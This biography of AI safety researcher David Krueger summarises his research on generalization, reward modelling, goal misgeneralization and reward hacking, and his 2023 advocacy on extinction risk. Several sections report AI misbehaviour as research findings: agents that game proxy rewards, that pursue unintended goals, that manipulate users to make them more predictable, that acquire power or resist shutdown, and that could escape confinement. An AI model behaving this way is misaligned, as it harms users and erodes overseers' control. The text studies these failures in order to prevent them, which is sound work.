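# David Krueger: a professional biography

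## Training at Mila and an internship at DeepMind, 2013 to 2021

David Krueger is a machine-learning researcher who works on the risk of human extinction from artificial intelligence (AI). He trained at Mila, the Quebec Artificial Intelligence Institute in Montréal, and then ran an AI safety group at the University of Cambridge from 2021 to 2024. In 2023 he initiated a public statement on extinction risk from AI and joined the founding team of the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce. He returned to Montréal in November 2024. He is an assistant professor at the Université de Montréal, according to Mila's *David Scott Krueger*. In 2025 he founded Evitable, a nonprofit that campaigns against the race to build AI far beyond human ability.

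Most of his research concerns deep learning, which is machine learning with neural networks of many layers. Such a network's behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written rules. A programmer supplies data, a numerical measure of how bad each output is (the "loss"), and a procedure that adjusts the network's internal weights step by step to reduce the loss. This method works very well, but the programmer has little idea how the finished network reaches its answers. AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what its users intend. An existential risk, or x-risk, is a risk of human extinction or of a comparably permanent loss.

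Krueger's doctoral thesis, *AI Alignment and Generalization in Deep Learning* (2021), connects these ideas in an argument about AI agents with long-term goals. Almost any such goal is easier to reach with more resources and without the danger of being switched off, so even a chess program that planned far enough ahead would have reason to acquire power. Designers are also bad at stating goals precisely. In one well-known case, a boat-racing game gave points for passing checkpoints, and the trained agent kept circling through the same checkpoint, crashing as it went, without progressing in the race. Krueger expects people to build dangerous systems anyway, because caution reduces performance and competitors will not wait. He considers the argument about faulty goals grounds for concern, but not conclusive.

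Krueger completed his first degree, in mathematics, at Reed College in Oregon in 2011. He began working on deep learning in 2013 at the Université de Montréal, where he finished a master's degree in 2015 under Yoshua Bengio, the founder of Mila, and Roland Memisevic. Aaron Courville supervised his doctorate. The thesis is dated December 2021, and the university awarded the degree in 2022. CIFAR, the Canadian research organisation that funds his chair, lists all three degrees on its page *David Krueger*. During the doctorate he spent part of 2017 at Element AI, a Montréal company, and February to July 2018 at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, where he worked under Jan Leike on managing the incentives of AI systems.

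Krueger was worried about extinction before he began his career. The Future of Life Institute, which funds AI safety research, published a profile, *David Krueger*, while he was at Cambridge. In a statement there he wrote, "I got into AI because I was worried about the societal impacts." He added that the world faces a problem of global coordination in which technical research "is unlikely to play a decisive" part. This view is unusual for a technical researcher, and it helps to explain why his papers from these years cover both network training and the behaviour of competing developers.

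### Benchmarks and alignment in the doctoral thesis

The thesis collects four articles. Krueger writes in its introduction that he did not choose these projects mainly for their effect on existential risk, though he judged in retrospect that all of them probably made some progress on alignment. He connects them by arguing that a high score on a benchmark, a standard test researchers use to compare systems, is often good evidence of what a system can do but poor evidence of whether it does what its users meant.

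The reason is that researchers usually test a network on data held back from the same source as its training data. Many different rules can score equally well on such a test, including rules that no human would use. A classifier trained on photographs of cows in pastures may depend on the grass, and the test will not reveal this if the held-back photographs also show pastures. Someone who cares only about capability can accept any rule that scores well, but a user who wants the system to recognise cows needs a rule that also works when the cow is on a beach.

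Krueger was interested in out-of-distribution generalization, which is how well a trained system performs on data that differ systematically from its training data. Testing a system under new conditions helps to show which rule it learned. He worried most about "apparent alignment", in which a system does its task well enough to look useful while its serious failures escape notice because they are rare, slow or subtle. His Cambridge group later studied a related failure called goal misgeneralization.

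*A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* examines why networks large enough to memorise random labels still generalise well when trained on real ones. Krueger and his co-authors found that networks learn simple patterns first and memorise later. *Bayesian Hypernetworks* and *Neural Autoregressive Flows* together provide a way, in principle, to represent uncertainty about a network's weights. A system that can detect when its predictions are unreliable could hand the decision to a person.

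The remaining article takes on the cow problem directly. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)*, assume that the training data come from several environments, and they call the average loss in an environment its "risk". Ordinary training pushes down the total. In the version of REx that worked best, training pushes down

β · Var(R₁, …, Rₘ) + (R₁ + … + Rₘ)

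where R₁ to Rₘ are the risks in the m environments, Var is the variance among them, and β sets the weight of that penalty. With β at zero this is ordinary training. As β rises, the network has to do about equally well everywhere, even at the cost of doing worse in the easiest environment. The idea is that a misleading cue rarely helps to the same degree in every environment, so a network that depends on it will show unequal risks.

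Colored MNIST, a test devised by Martin Arjovsky and colleagues, isolates the effect. The network must classify handwritten digits, each coloured red or green, as low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9). Green digits are high 80 percent of the time in one training environment and 90 percent in the other, but only 10 percent of the time in the test environment. The designers also flipped a quarter of the labels, so shape allows at most 75 percent accuracy in any environment. Colour is therefore a better clue than shape during training but misleading in the test. Ordinary training reached 87.4 percent accuracy on the training data and 17.1 percent on the test, far worse than chance. REx reached 71.5 percent in training and 68.7 percent on the test. A network that saw the digits only in grey, and so could not use colour, scored 73.0 percent.

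Krueger also proved that, in linear systems, a model with equal risks across environments must use the true causes of what it predicts if the environments include three distinct interventions on each input variable. A wrong model can have equal risks under at most two of those interventions, because the intervention values would have to solve the same quadratic equation.

The Colored MNIST result, however, overstates how well REx works. Krueger and his co-authors acknowledge that they tuned its settings on the test data, which nobody has in advance in practice. They therefore also ran REx on four datasets from DomainBed, a suite that Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz built for fair comparisons, and chose the settings using only the training environments. REx then lost its advantage over ordinary training. It scored 85.8 percent against 85.7 on a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons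 and sketches, 66.7 against 67.5 on pictures of office and household objects, and 52.1 against 52.0 on DomainBed's version of Colored MNIST. Another known weakness is that REx cannot distinguish an environment where the network has learned too little from one where the data are simply noisier, and it may lower performance in other environments to match.

Krueger acknowledged in the thesis that ordinary training had beaten the specialised methods once researchers evaluated them properly, and that two years of work on the underlying principle had brought limited success. By the end of the doctorate, the diagnosis of what benchmarks miss had held up better than the remedy.

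### Learning what people want

At DeepMind, Krueger worked on *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018). The paper starts from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical score, the reward function. Unlike a game, running a business does not come with such a score. The paper proposes that a system might learn the score from its users if one chosen by the designer captures too little of what they want.

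Reward modelling fills the gap in two steps. First, a user gives feedback on the agent's behaviour, for example by saying which of two attempts is better, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to predict those judgments. The agent then trains to maximise the reward model's score. In practice, both steps happen at once. Separating what to achieve from how to achieve it lets developers inspect the goal on its own. The scheme depends on two assumptions stated in the paper: that a machine can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks judging a result is easier than producing it.

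The weak point is reward hacking, in which the agent scores higher on a proxy reward but lower on the true one. Leike and colleagues present an experiment with Atari games in which researchers froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent against it. The reward model's score kept rising while the game score collapsed. Collecting feedback throughout training helps because the user can correct a loophole once the agent has found it. Leike and colleagues said that whether this would be enough in practice was one of the biggest open questions about the approach.

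Some results are too long or too technical for a person to judge. For these the authors propose recursive reward modelling, in which an agent trained on an easier task helps the user evaluate the next agent. If the task is to write a fantasy novel, for example, reading every draft would take far too long. Simpler agents, themselves trained by reward modelling, could help the user grade the novel by summarising the plot, checking the grammar and tracing how the characters develop. The user does a smaller share of the work with each round, and small errors might grow from one agent to the next. If the errors stay within bounds, the authors suggest, one could argue that the whole chain is aligned by reasoning from each agent to the next, as in a mathematical proof by induction.

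One section of the paper discusses how tests, interpretability (methods for understanding a network's internal workings) and formal proofs might justify trust in an agent trained this way. In his thesis, Krueger singled out this emphasis as a contribution he was proud of. He wrote that even with a perfect solution to the problem of specifying goals, deploying a powerful system would be irresponsible without justified confidence that the solution worked. He thought getting that confidence was the hardest technical part of existential safety. He did not expect sufficient evidence for highly advanced systems any time soon, and suggested that it might be prudent to delay them significantly in the meantime.

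The basic scheme spread quickly, and from 2022 chatbot developers made it a standard stage of training, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback. By 2025 and 2026 they combined it with rewards that a computer can check, such as whether a program passes its tests, but models still found ways to game both kinds of reward. The recursive version continues mainly in research on using AI to help people check the work of other AI. In his statement to the Future of Life Institute, Krueger called reward modelling one of the most promising approaches in the short term. His reservations were that it needs good generalization and that it still trains agents by reinforcement learning, which pulls them towards acquiring power.

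### Changing the users instead of serving them

Another weakness of human feedback is that a system can get better marks by changing the people who give them. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020), which Krueger began at DeepMind, illustrates this with a recommender system whose developers measure how accurately it predicts what users will click. The system can improve its accuracy by getting better at prediction or by making users more predictable, for instance by narrowing their interests or driving away the ones who are hard to predict. Krueger and his coauthors call this change in a system's own inputs auto-induced distributional shift.

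A common safeguard is to train a short-sighted system, which gains nothing now from influencing users later. The incentive to influence them is still present, but the authors describe it as hidden from the learner. To find out how easily it could be revealed, they built two very small environments, which they call unit tests.

In one of them, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But guessing above 0.5 for one removes the randomness from the other at the next step, so the learner can accept a worse score now to make its task easier later.

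The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own past self. Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round but reduces the next round's reward by a full point. An agent that counts only the present reward should therefore defect every time. Cooperating is a failure in this test because it stands for any present sacrifice that changes the future to the agent's advantage.

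Plain learning algorithms passed both tests, but many failed once the researchers added population-based training, a common technique that runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the weakest fifth with copies of the strongest fifth. Each learner remained as short-sighted as before, but those that had cooperated in the previous round were in a better position, so they were more likely to be copied. Failures became more frequent with larger populations and shorter intervals between copies.

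Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's reward, failed in three of five runs without any such outer layer, cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time. This happens because the agent mostly repeats its last action, so cooperation usually follows cooperation, for a reward of zero, and defection usually follows defection, for a reward of minus one half. The agent can then rate cooperation as highly as defection, even if it considers only the current round's reward.

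Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. With population-based training, it became accurate sooner, and its users' interests and the make-up of its audience shifted faster. The extra shift appeared only at accuracies above 60 percent, which suggests that a weak system may look harmless where a stronger one would not. The researchers built the possibility of influence into the simulation, so the experiment does not estimate how much real platforms change their users. It does show that changing only the training method, while keeping the same performance measure, can make a system behave quite differently.

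As a remedy, they proposed rotating learners through parallel copies of the environment, so that each one's sacrifices benefit whichever learner arrives next. This reduced failures in the unit tests to nearly the level of the plain algorithms, except in some small populations with very frequent copying. It did not work in the news simulation.

### Many developers and the case for coordination

All of this work concerns one system and the people who train or use it. In June 2020 Krueger took a broader view in a paper with Andrew Critch, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) examines the possible value to human survival of 29 technical research directions, and the harm each might do. Critch and Krueger address researchers who already take the possibility of an AI catastrophe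 seriously and want to know what to work on, and do not argue that one is likely.

Critch and Krueger's central concept is "prepotent" AI, meaning technology whose deployment would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and which no group of humans could then stop. A system could be prepotent without being more intelligent than people in every field. A virus can kill a much more intelligent host by copying itself faster than the immune system responds, and a machine that replicated quickly enough might similarly be prepotent. Because humans need a narrow range of temperature, air, water and food, Critch and Krueger reason that most large and unstoppable changes to the planet would be fatal unless somebody had taken great care to prevent it.

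They also doubt that aligning one system with one user would be enough. Any useful capability will soon exist in many copies, serving people with different aims, and harm may come from how the copies interact. The dangerous social conditions they list include races between developers, the economic displacement of humans, and human enfeeblement. Krueger later made the point with a thought experiment in which everyone wakes up tomorrow a million times smarter, as if each person had a perfectly obedient and brilliant AI. He thought it highly plausible that the institutions that now restrain destructive competition would break down, since people would quickly find ways around them.

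In the thesis, Krueger treats competition as a cause of existential risk in its own right. More safety testing delays a product, and requiring human approval for each decision slows it down. Limiting how far ahead a system plans makes it safer but less effective. A developer that takes these precautions will struggle to compete with one that does not. Safety from extinction is also a common good, so each developer will tolerate more risk than is best for everyone.

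Krueger wrote that the most obvious solution would be for all of humanity to coordinate to keep the estimated risk below an agreed level, such as 1 percent per century. He admitted that it was hard to imagine how this would work in practice. Technical research could make coordination easier, because each advance in alignment leaves fewer kinds of system to forbid. If research made no progress, people might still agree to build nothing more dangerous than the systems already in use, for instance by "prohibiting AI research and development entirely" until adequate safety procedures existed. He noted that, at the extreme, such a ban could mean delaying or giving up cures for many diseases and any help AI might offer against other threats to human survival.

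## The AI safety group at Cambridge, 2021 to 2024

Krueger was an assistant professor at the University of Cambridge from June 2021, half a year before the date on his doctoral thesis, until September 2024. He led a group in the Department of Engineering's Computational and Biological Learning Lab. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy organisation, mistakenly calls him a professor of computer science. His lab profile lists research interests including reward modelling, generalization, preventing the deployment of socially harmful AI, and evaluating "speculative concerns about more advanced future AI systems". Umang Bhatt, a teaching assistant on the course Inference, names Krueger as one of its two lecturers in 2022 and 2023.

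From February 2022 Krueger was a research affiliate of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a Cambridge institute that studies threats to human survival. He was also affiliated with Critch's centre in Berkeley, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, and with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. He remained an associate member of Mila from 2022 to 2024. His link to another Cambridge institute, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, was through joint papers. For example, John Burden of that centre worked with him on a 22-author paper, published in 2023, about the harms of increasingly agentic algorithms.

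### Building the group

Donors worried about catastrophic risk from AI provided much of the group's early funding. The Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that makes grants on such risks, offered up to $200,000 for PhD students and computing, according to its report *May 2021* (2021). The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which the same grantmakers run, says they offered the money partly because the group had fewer than two graphics processors per member, none of them state of the art. Neural networks are trained on these chips, and a single training run in one of the group's best-known studies took about 30 hours on one of them. The grantmakers also hoped that Krueger, as a professor, would train a steady supply of safety researchers, and that his group, one of Europe's first independent alignment groups, would raise the field's standing there.

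Two larger grants followed in the first half of 2021. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists $1,000,000 from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, recommended $250,000 over four years. The three awards totaled as much as $1.45 million. In April 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended $14.5 million for alignment projects at many universities, and Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* lists Krueger as a recipient under "truthful and honest AI". Open Philanthropy also gave $140,050 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that helps university researchers, for its collaboration with him.

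By January 2023, Krueger had seven PhD students but had chosen not to set them a research agenda. He explained this choice to the podcaster Michaël Trazzi, who published extracts as *David Krueger on AI Alignment in Academia, Coordination and Testing Intuitions* (2023). Krueger called "agenda" "a very grandiose term" and said he had looked for talented people who understood machine learning, cared about the problem and would be pleasant to work with. He wanted to see what they did together.

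This approach produced ideas that Krueger had not had. Jack Koch and Krueger's student Lauro Langosco independently thought of the experiments on goal misgeneralization that became one of the group's best-known papers, and a first version was already public when Krueger joined the project. The drawback was scattered output. Krueger's bibliography on csauthors.net for these years includes papers on data poisoning, scaling laws, interpretability, chest X-rays and weather forecasting, and most of them do not build on one another. Reward learning is an exception, with papers in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The group's theoretical treatment of a remedy for goal misgeneralization came four years after the first version of that paper. A group with a single programme would probably have followed up its own findings sooner.

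### The case for coordination in the 2023 interview

Krueger did not expect his students' research to make advanced AI safe. "I don't think alignment is a problem that can be solved," he told Trazzi. He thought researchers could keep improving their methods, but not enough to ensure existential safety. He therefore argued again for coordination, as he had in his thesis, and added that any agreement to hold back would need wide support among academics and the public, since the small community already convinced of the danger could not bring it about alone. He wanted that community and mainstream machine-learning researchers to understand each other better.

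Krueger thought more of the risk from AI came from the trade-off between safety and performance described in his thesis than from the field spending too little on research, which worried many people in AI safety. Developers face this trade-off whenever they build and release a system, and he did not expect it to disappear, however far alignment research advanced.

His pessimism was a judgment, and he did not prove that the bar was out of reach. He also doubted some of the stronger claims in his own camp. Some writers imagined an AI that answers only one yes-or-no question a day but still works out the whole outside world from tiny rounding errors in its hardware. Krueger's intuition was that it couldn't, and he wanted researchers to test how much a system can infer from such limited data. He thought it more plausible that an AI confined to a narrow domain might hold many possible models of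 the world, then quickly become much more capable once it got out and could see which one was true.

In a 2023 interview with the University of Cambridge, *How can AI safety research reduce the risks of AI?*, he said he was also interested in "finding problems for which we have no technical solutions" and bringing them to researchers' and regulators' attention. Two of the group's papers reflect this interest. Each takes a concern that people had mostly argued about informally and makes it precise enough to test or prove.

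### Capable agents with the wrong goal

Since at least 2016, writers on internet forums had discussed the possibility of a trained system learning an unintended goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations. Many systems perform badly in unfamiliar conditions. In goal misgeneralization, the agent stays competent but pursues the wrong goal, which is potentially worse because a skilful agent can reach bad outcomes that a clumsy one cannot.

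The main experiment used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else scores. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels, always with the coin at the far right. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agent still ran skilfully to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward during training, so the agent could not learn from the reward which of the two was the goal.

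The researchers then trained further agents with the coin placed at random in some of the levels. Randomising just 2 percent of levels greatly reduced the failure, and randomising more reduced it further. They also measured how often an agent would hit an invisible coin by accident. Even the agent trained only with the coin at the far right collected it somewhat more often than that, so it had not learned to ignore coins entirely.

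In a second game, a mouse searches a maze for cheese. Agents trained with the cheese always in the upper right corner still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Krueger proposed an experiment in which the researchers placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and gradually enlarged the region. The agents improved as the region grew, but they kept using location as a cue until it was quite large, even though going to the corner no longer guaranteed the cheese.

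Another version of the maze removed location as a clue. The researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials. This was a mistake only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines, and it could have succeeded in training by following either shape or colour.

The training algorithm has two parts, an "actor" that chooses moves and a "critic" that estimates future reward. In CoinRun, the critic's estimates were highest near the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made that wall permeable, the actor ran through it all 114 times it got there, past the spot the critic rated highest. The two parts had learned different wrong goals, so correcting the critic might still leave an agent that misbehaved.

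Krueger also suggested how to define the failure formally. The definition compares two explanations of an agent's path, τ: that the agent was pursuing some goal, and that it was following fixed reactions to whatever was in front of it. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little of the intended reward in the new conditions and, on average,

p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

where each side is the probability of the path under one explanation. In a small grid world, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old location came from a goal-directed agent. For a path that mostly wandered at random, it gave 0.07. The calculation soon becomes infeasible in larger environments, and it requires a prior judgment about which goals are likely. For CoinRun, the researchers had to infer the goal from what the agent did.

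*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reproduced the CoinRun failure and found that modest variety in coin placement prevented it. An agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each level could find them anywhere in new levels. The two studies together might suggest that a few unusual training examples are enough to prevent the failure.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025), which Krueger co-authored after he had moved to Montréal, showed that the necessary number varies. If an agent can score between 0 and 1 on each level, and the cheese is away from the corner in one level out of 200, an agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.005 on average. Training never finds the exact best behaviour, and if it stops within 0.005 of the best average score, it may produce this agent.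 Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that, in general, an agent with the wrong goal can pass as nearly optimal if the share of levels that distinguish the two goals is no larger than the error that training tolerates.

Their remedy is to train against regret, the gap between the best possible score on a level and the agent's score:

regret(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

Here θ is a level, π is the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions), V is the expected score, and the maximum is over all possible policies π′. An adversary picks the levels where regret is greatest, and the agent trains to minimize that worst-case regret. If the agent ignores the cheese, the adversary can keep moving the cheese away from the corner until the agent's regret is high.

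The guarantee relies on the agent being able to see which level it is in, which means that some policy is optimal, with no regret, on every level. A policy within ε of this ideal has regret of at most ε on each level, and therefore on any mixture of levels it meets after training. The proof also assumes that the adversary can produce the levels that matter and that the reward is correct in them. The researchers acknowledge that designers may well have specified the reward badly for rare situations.

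They tested the idea in three grid worlds. Ordinary training needed about 10 percent of levels to distinguish the goals in two of them, and about 1 percent in the third. In the maze where the cheese was usually in a corner, all the regret-based methods succeeded with 1 percent of such levels. The best combination worked in every world at every nonzero share they tried, down to one level in 100,000, but it relied on an "oracle" that calculated the best possible score exactly.

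Without the oracle, the adversary has to estimate the best possible score on a level from the highest score achieved there so far. This did not work in a world where the mouse collects keys to open chests. High scores on the levels that mattered were hard to reach by chance, so the adversary underestimated how much better the agent could have done, and one of the regret-based methods did worse than ordinary training. Minimax regret removes the failure in theory, but its benefit in practice depends on knowing the best possible score.

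### When a proxy reward is safe to optimise

In all these experiments the reward was right and the agent scored badly on it once conditions changed. Reward hacking is the opposite case, in which the reward is wrong and the agent scores well. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, for which Krueger was one of two equal lead contributors, gave what they describe as its first formal definition. Let J₁(π) be the expected total reward of a policy π under one reward function, and J₂(π) under another. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

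J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable, and an agent that improves its proxy score can never reduce its true one.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the true reward is 1 for each clean room. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone (1 point) above cleaning the other two rooms (0 points), although the true rewards are 1 and 2. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom equally is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or does not, because no choice of rooms then scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward.

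Even this safe proxy fails if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the kitchen is truly worth 1 but scores 0 on the proxy. Tossing a coin to decide whether to clean only the attic averages 0.5 on both, so the proxy ranks it higher even though it is the worse policy.

The paper's main theorem extends this point to the set of all stochastic policies, meaning policies that may choose actions at random. Over this set, two reward functions are unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank every policy in the same order. A proxy that is simpler than the true reward in any useful way is therefore hackable.

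One short version of the proof starts with an unhackable pair in which neither reward is constant. Some policy is then best by both rewards, and some policy is worst by both. Following the best policy with probability λ and the worst otherwise gives a mixture whose scores on both rewards rise steadily as λ goes from 0 to 1. Any other policy π matches the mixture at some λ = a on the first reward and at some λ = b on the second. If a and b differ, one reward ranks π above the mixture halfway between them and the other ranks it below, which makes the pair hackable and contradicts the assumption. So a must equal b for every policy, and the two rewards rank all policies identically.

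The theorem still applies to the set of nearly optimal policies and to the set of nearly deterministic ones, because both contain enough small variations. Useful unhackable pairs always exist when the list of policies is finite. Krueger and his co-authors concluded that developers must limit the available policies, limit how hard the system optimises, or avoid reward maximisation. They regarded learned rewards as almost certainly hackable. They advised using reward modelling, which Krueger had helped to develop at DeepMind, only to train a policy in a controlled setting, and validating that policy before deployment.

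The theorem is less alarming than it sounds because its definition counts every possible disagreement between the two rewards, including ones that no training process would encounter. A dishwashing robot's reward is hackable partly because some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, but the robot will not find that policy while learning to wash dishes. Skalse and colleagues called their definition "arguably too strict" and noted that developers had so far usually avoided reward hacking by taking some care. Krueger told the University of Cambridge that arbitrarily small errors in a reward could make optimising it unsafe. The theorem supports this as a possibility but does not establish how likely it is.

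*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw et al., 2024) proposed a definition closer to what developers worry about. It starts from an existing base policy, such as typical human driving, and requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under that policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy. A robot that neglects the kitchen but still cleans better than the old one would not be reward hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this looser definition in its proofs. The looser definition is more useful for judging a particular system, whereas the one from Krueger's group sets out the conditions for ruling out harm in advance.

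### A survey of open problems, and the students

Both papers study small agents trained by reinforcement learning. Meanwhile, Krueger had become interested in large models trained on fixed datasets. In his statement to the Future of Life Institute, he asked whether such models might develop forms of agency that nobody had trained into them, and how people could safely use a capable but misaligned model.

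The group's broadest work on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, is *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov et al., 2024), a survey of more than 100 pages. It sets out 18 challenges and more than 200 research questions, each roughly the size of a dissertation. Usman Anwar of Krueger's group led the 42 authors, who included Yoshua Bengio, and Krueger advised. They wrote mainly for junior researchers and newcomers looking for a problem to work on.

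Seven of the challenges concern scientific understanding of the models, six concern methods of training and deployment, and five concern society. Several repeat positions Krueger had held for years. One is that making each AI system safe does not make a group of them safe, as he and Critch had argued in 2020. Another is that researchers poorly understand the trade-offs between safety and performance. He had told Trazzi that these trade-offs were the source of most of the risk.

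The survey calls a system aligned if it is "trying" to behave as its developer intends, and safe if it is unlikely to contribute to unplanned harm. An aligned system may still be unsafe if it is incompetent or its developer's aims conflict with other people's. The survey prioritizes problems that were ready for research and relevant to current or forthcoming models, and leaves out more speculative ones. This makes it a practical guide, though it does not say how many of the 18 challenges researchers would have to overcome before it would be acceptable to build a much more powerful system.

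Anwar had received £5,000 from Open Philanthropy for research with Krueger. Open Philanthropy had also chosen Langosco for a fellowship in 2022, while he was Krueger's PhD student. Langosco later became involved in funding other people's work. He co-wrote *Long Term Future Fund March 2024 Payout Recommendations* (2024), which reports eleven months of grants by the Long Term Future Fund. The fund had helped to pay for the Cambridge group's first computers.

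## The 2023 extinction statement and work for the British government

In April 2023, while he was running the Cambridge group, Krueger argued in the magazine *New Scientist* that it was not crazy to worry that AI would kill everyone on Earth. The White House press secretary had recently laughed at a question about whether this worry was crazy. In the comment, titled *Facing AI extinction* (Krueger, 2023), he also asked why so many AI researchers played down a danger that Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, had warned of. Later that year he had a part in two efforts to get the danger taken seriously, a public statement and a new team inside the British government.

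### The Statement on AI Risk

The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published the Statement on AI Risk on 30 May 2023. The one-sentence statement reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority ..."

More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed the statement, according to Roose (2023) in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio first, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, but Meta's leaders did not. Several signatories had played a part in Krueger's career, including his co-author Andrew Critch, his group's donor Jaan Tallinn, and Bengio.

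On its page for the *Statement on AI Risk*, the Center said it wanted to make the most severe risks easier to discuss, because people found it difficult to voice concern about them. It hoped to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took these risks seriously, so that each worried researcher would know about the others. Krueger later told Canadian members of parliament that human extinction had been a taboo subject for most of his time in the field, and that researchers feared for their careers if they raised it.

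The statement was short enough to attract people who disagreed about what to do. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) reported that no executives of the major AI companies had supported a March open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. The May statement asked for no pause, law or treaty, so it fell well short of the temporary ban on AI research that Krueger had raised as a possibility in his thesis.

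The statement's brevity also meant that signatories could interpret it differently. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, announced it on the forum LessWrong in *Statement on AI Extinction* (2023). A reader commented there that one signatory, the security expert Bruce Schneier, had since posted something close to a retraction. Schneier had apparently focused on the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war rather than on the word "extinction".

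Krueger says he initiated the statement. He told the Canadian MPs this, repeated it in a 2026 interview with Henri Mattila, *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, and cited it as a credential when appealing online for donations to Evitable. The evidence for the claim is his own account. The Center's press release does not mention him, Hendrycks credited nobody with the idea in his announcement, and the statement's page lists Krueger among the signatories as an assistant professor at Cambridge.

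None of this contradicts Krueger, who could have started the project before an organisation took over running it. A team was checking and publishing signatures when the statement came out. But Krueger does not say in these accounts whether he also wrote the statement or approached its signatories.

### Marketing, distraction and Krueger's reply

Some critics suspected that the warning served the companies whose leaders had signed it. Popular Science ran an article headlined *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same hype*. The Los Angeles Times recalled its columnist Brian Merchant's argument from March that "apocalyptic doomsaying" is good marketing for someone in the position of OpenAI's Sam Altman, because a product that might end the world must be a powerful one.

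The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz called the Center's funding opaque and speculated that the media campaign might be linked to AI executives' calls for regulation. Facebook and other social media companies had earlier asked for regulation and then had a say when governments wrote the laws.

These suspicions apply more to chief executives than to professors. Hinton had left Google that year to speak freely about the dangers. Krueger had worried about extinction since before he entered the field, and he had no product to sell. Still, a company can profit from a sincere warning. Krueger told the Canadian MPs that AI companies had begun to grow extremely powerful in 2023, which made the technology harder to regulate.

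Other critics object that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does. Krueger had answered this in his thesis, well before the statement. He believed that "historically exactly the opposite is true", because attention to any one concern about AI had tended to bring more attention to the rest. The other concerns he listed included algorithmic discrimination, unemployment, leaks of private data, autonomous weapons and the energy that AI consumes. He also thought that many of the remedies overlapped, because addressing them all required a better understanding of how to develop and deploy AI responsibly, and standards and laws to make sure that people did so. For similar reasons, he considered it misleading and divisive to call present harms "near-term" and extinction "long-term".

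He gave no figures for the historical claim, and it would be hard to test. Interest in every kind of AI risk has grown as AI has improved, so concern about one risk might not have caused concern about another. His point about remedies applies to some measures more than others. Independent testing could uncover both biased and dangerous systems, but a rule against discriminatory hiring software would do little about a system that nobody can switch off.

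### The Frontier AI Taskforce

Krueger told Mattila that he had hoped for a stronger reaction from governments after the statement. He then went to work for the British government. It had announced its AI taskforce in April 2023, with £100 million to carry out safety research and advise the government on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members*. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became the taskforce's chair in June. Hogarth found that the responsible department, which had about 1,500 civil servants, employed only one researcher in frontier AI, the most advanced systems of the day.

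The Frontier AI Taskforce set out to build a team that could test such systems independently. Hogarth warned in its *first progress report* (2023) that without a neutral third party, companies would be "marking their own homework". He recruited researchers from AI laboratories and safety organisations, and took on outside partners, including the Center for AI Safety.

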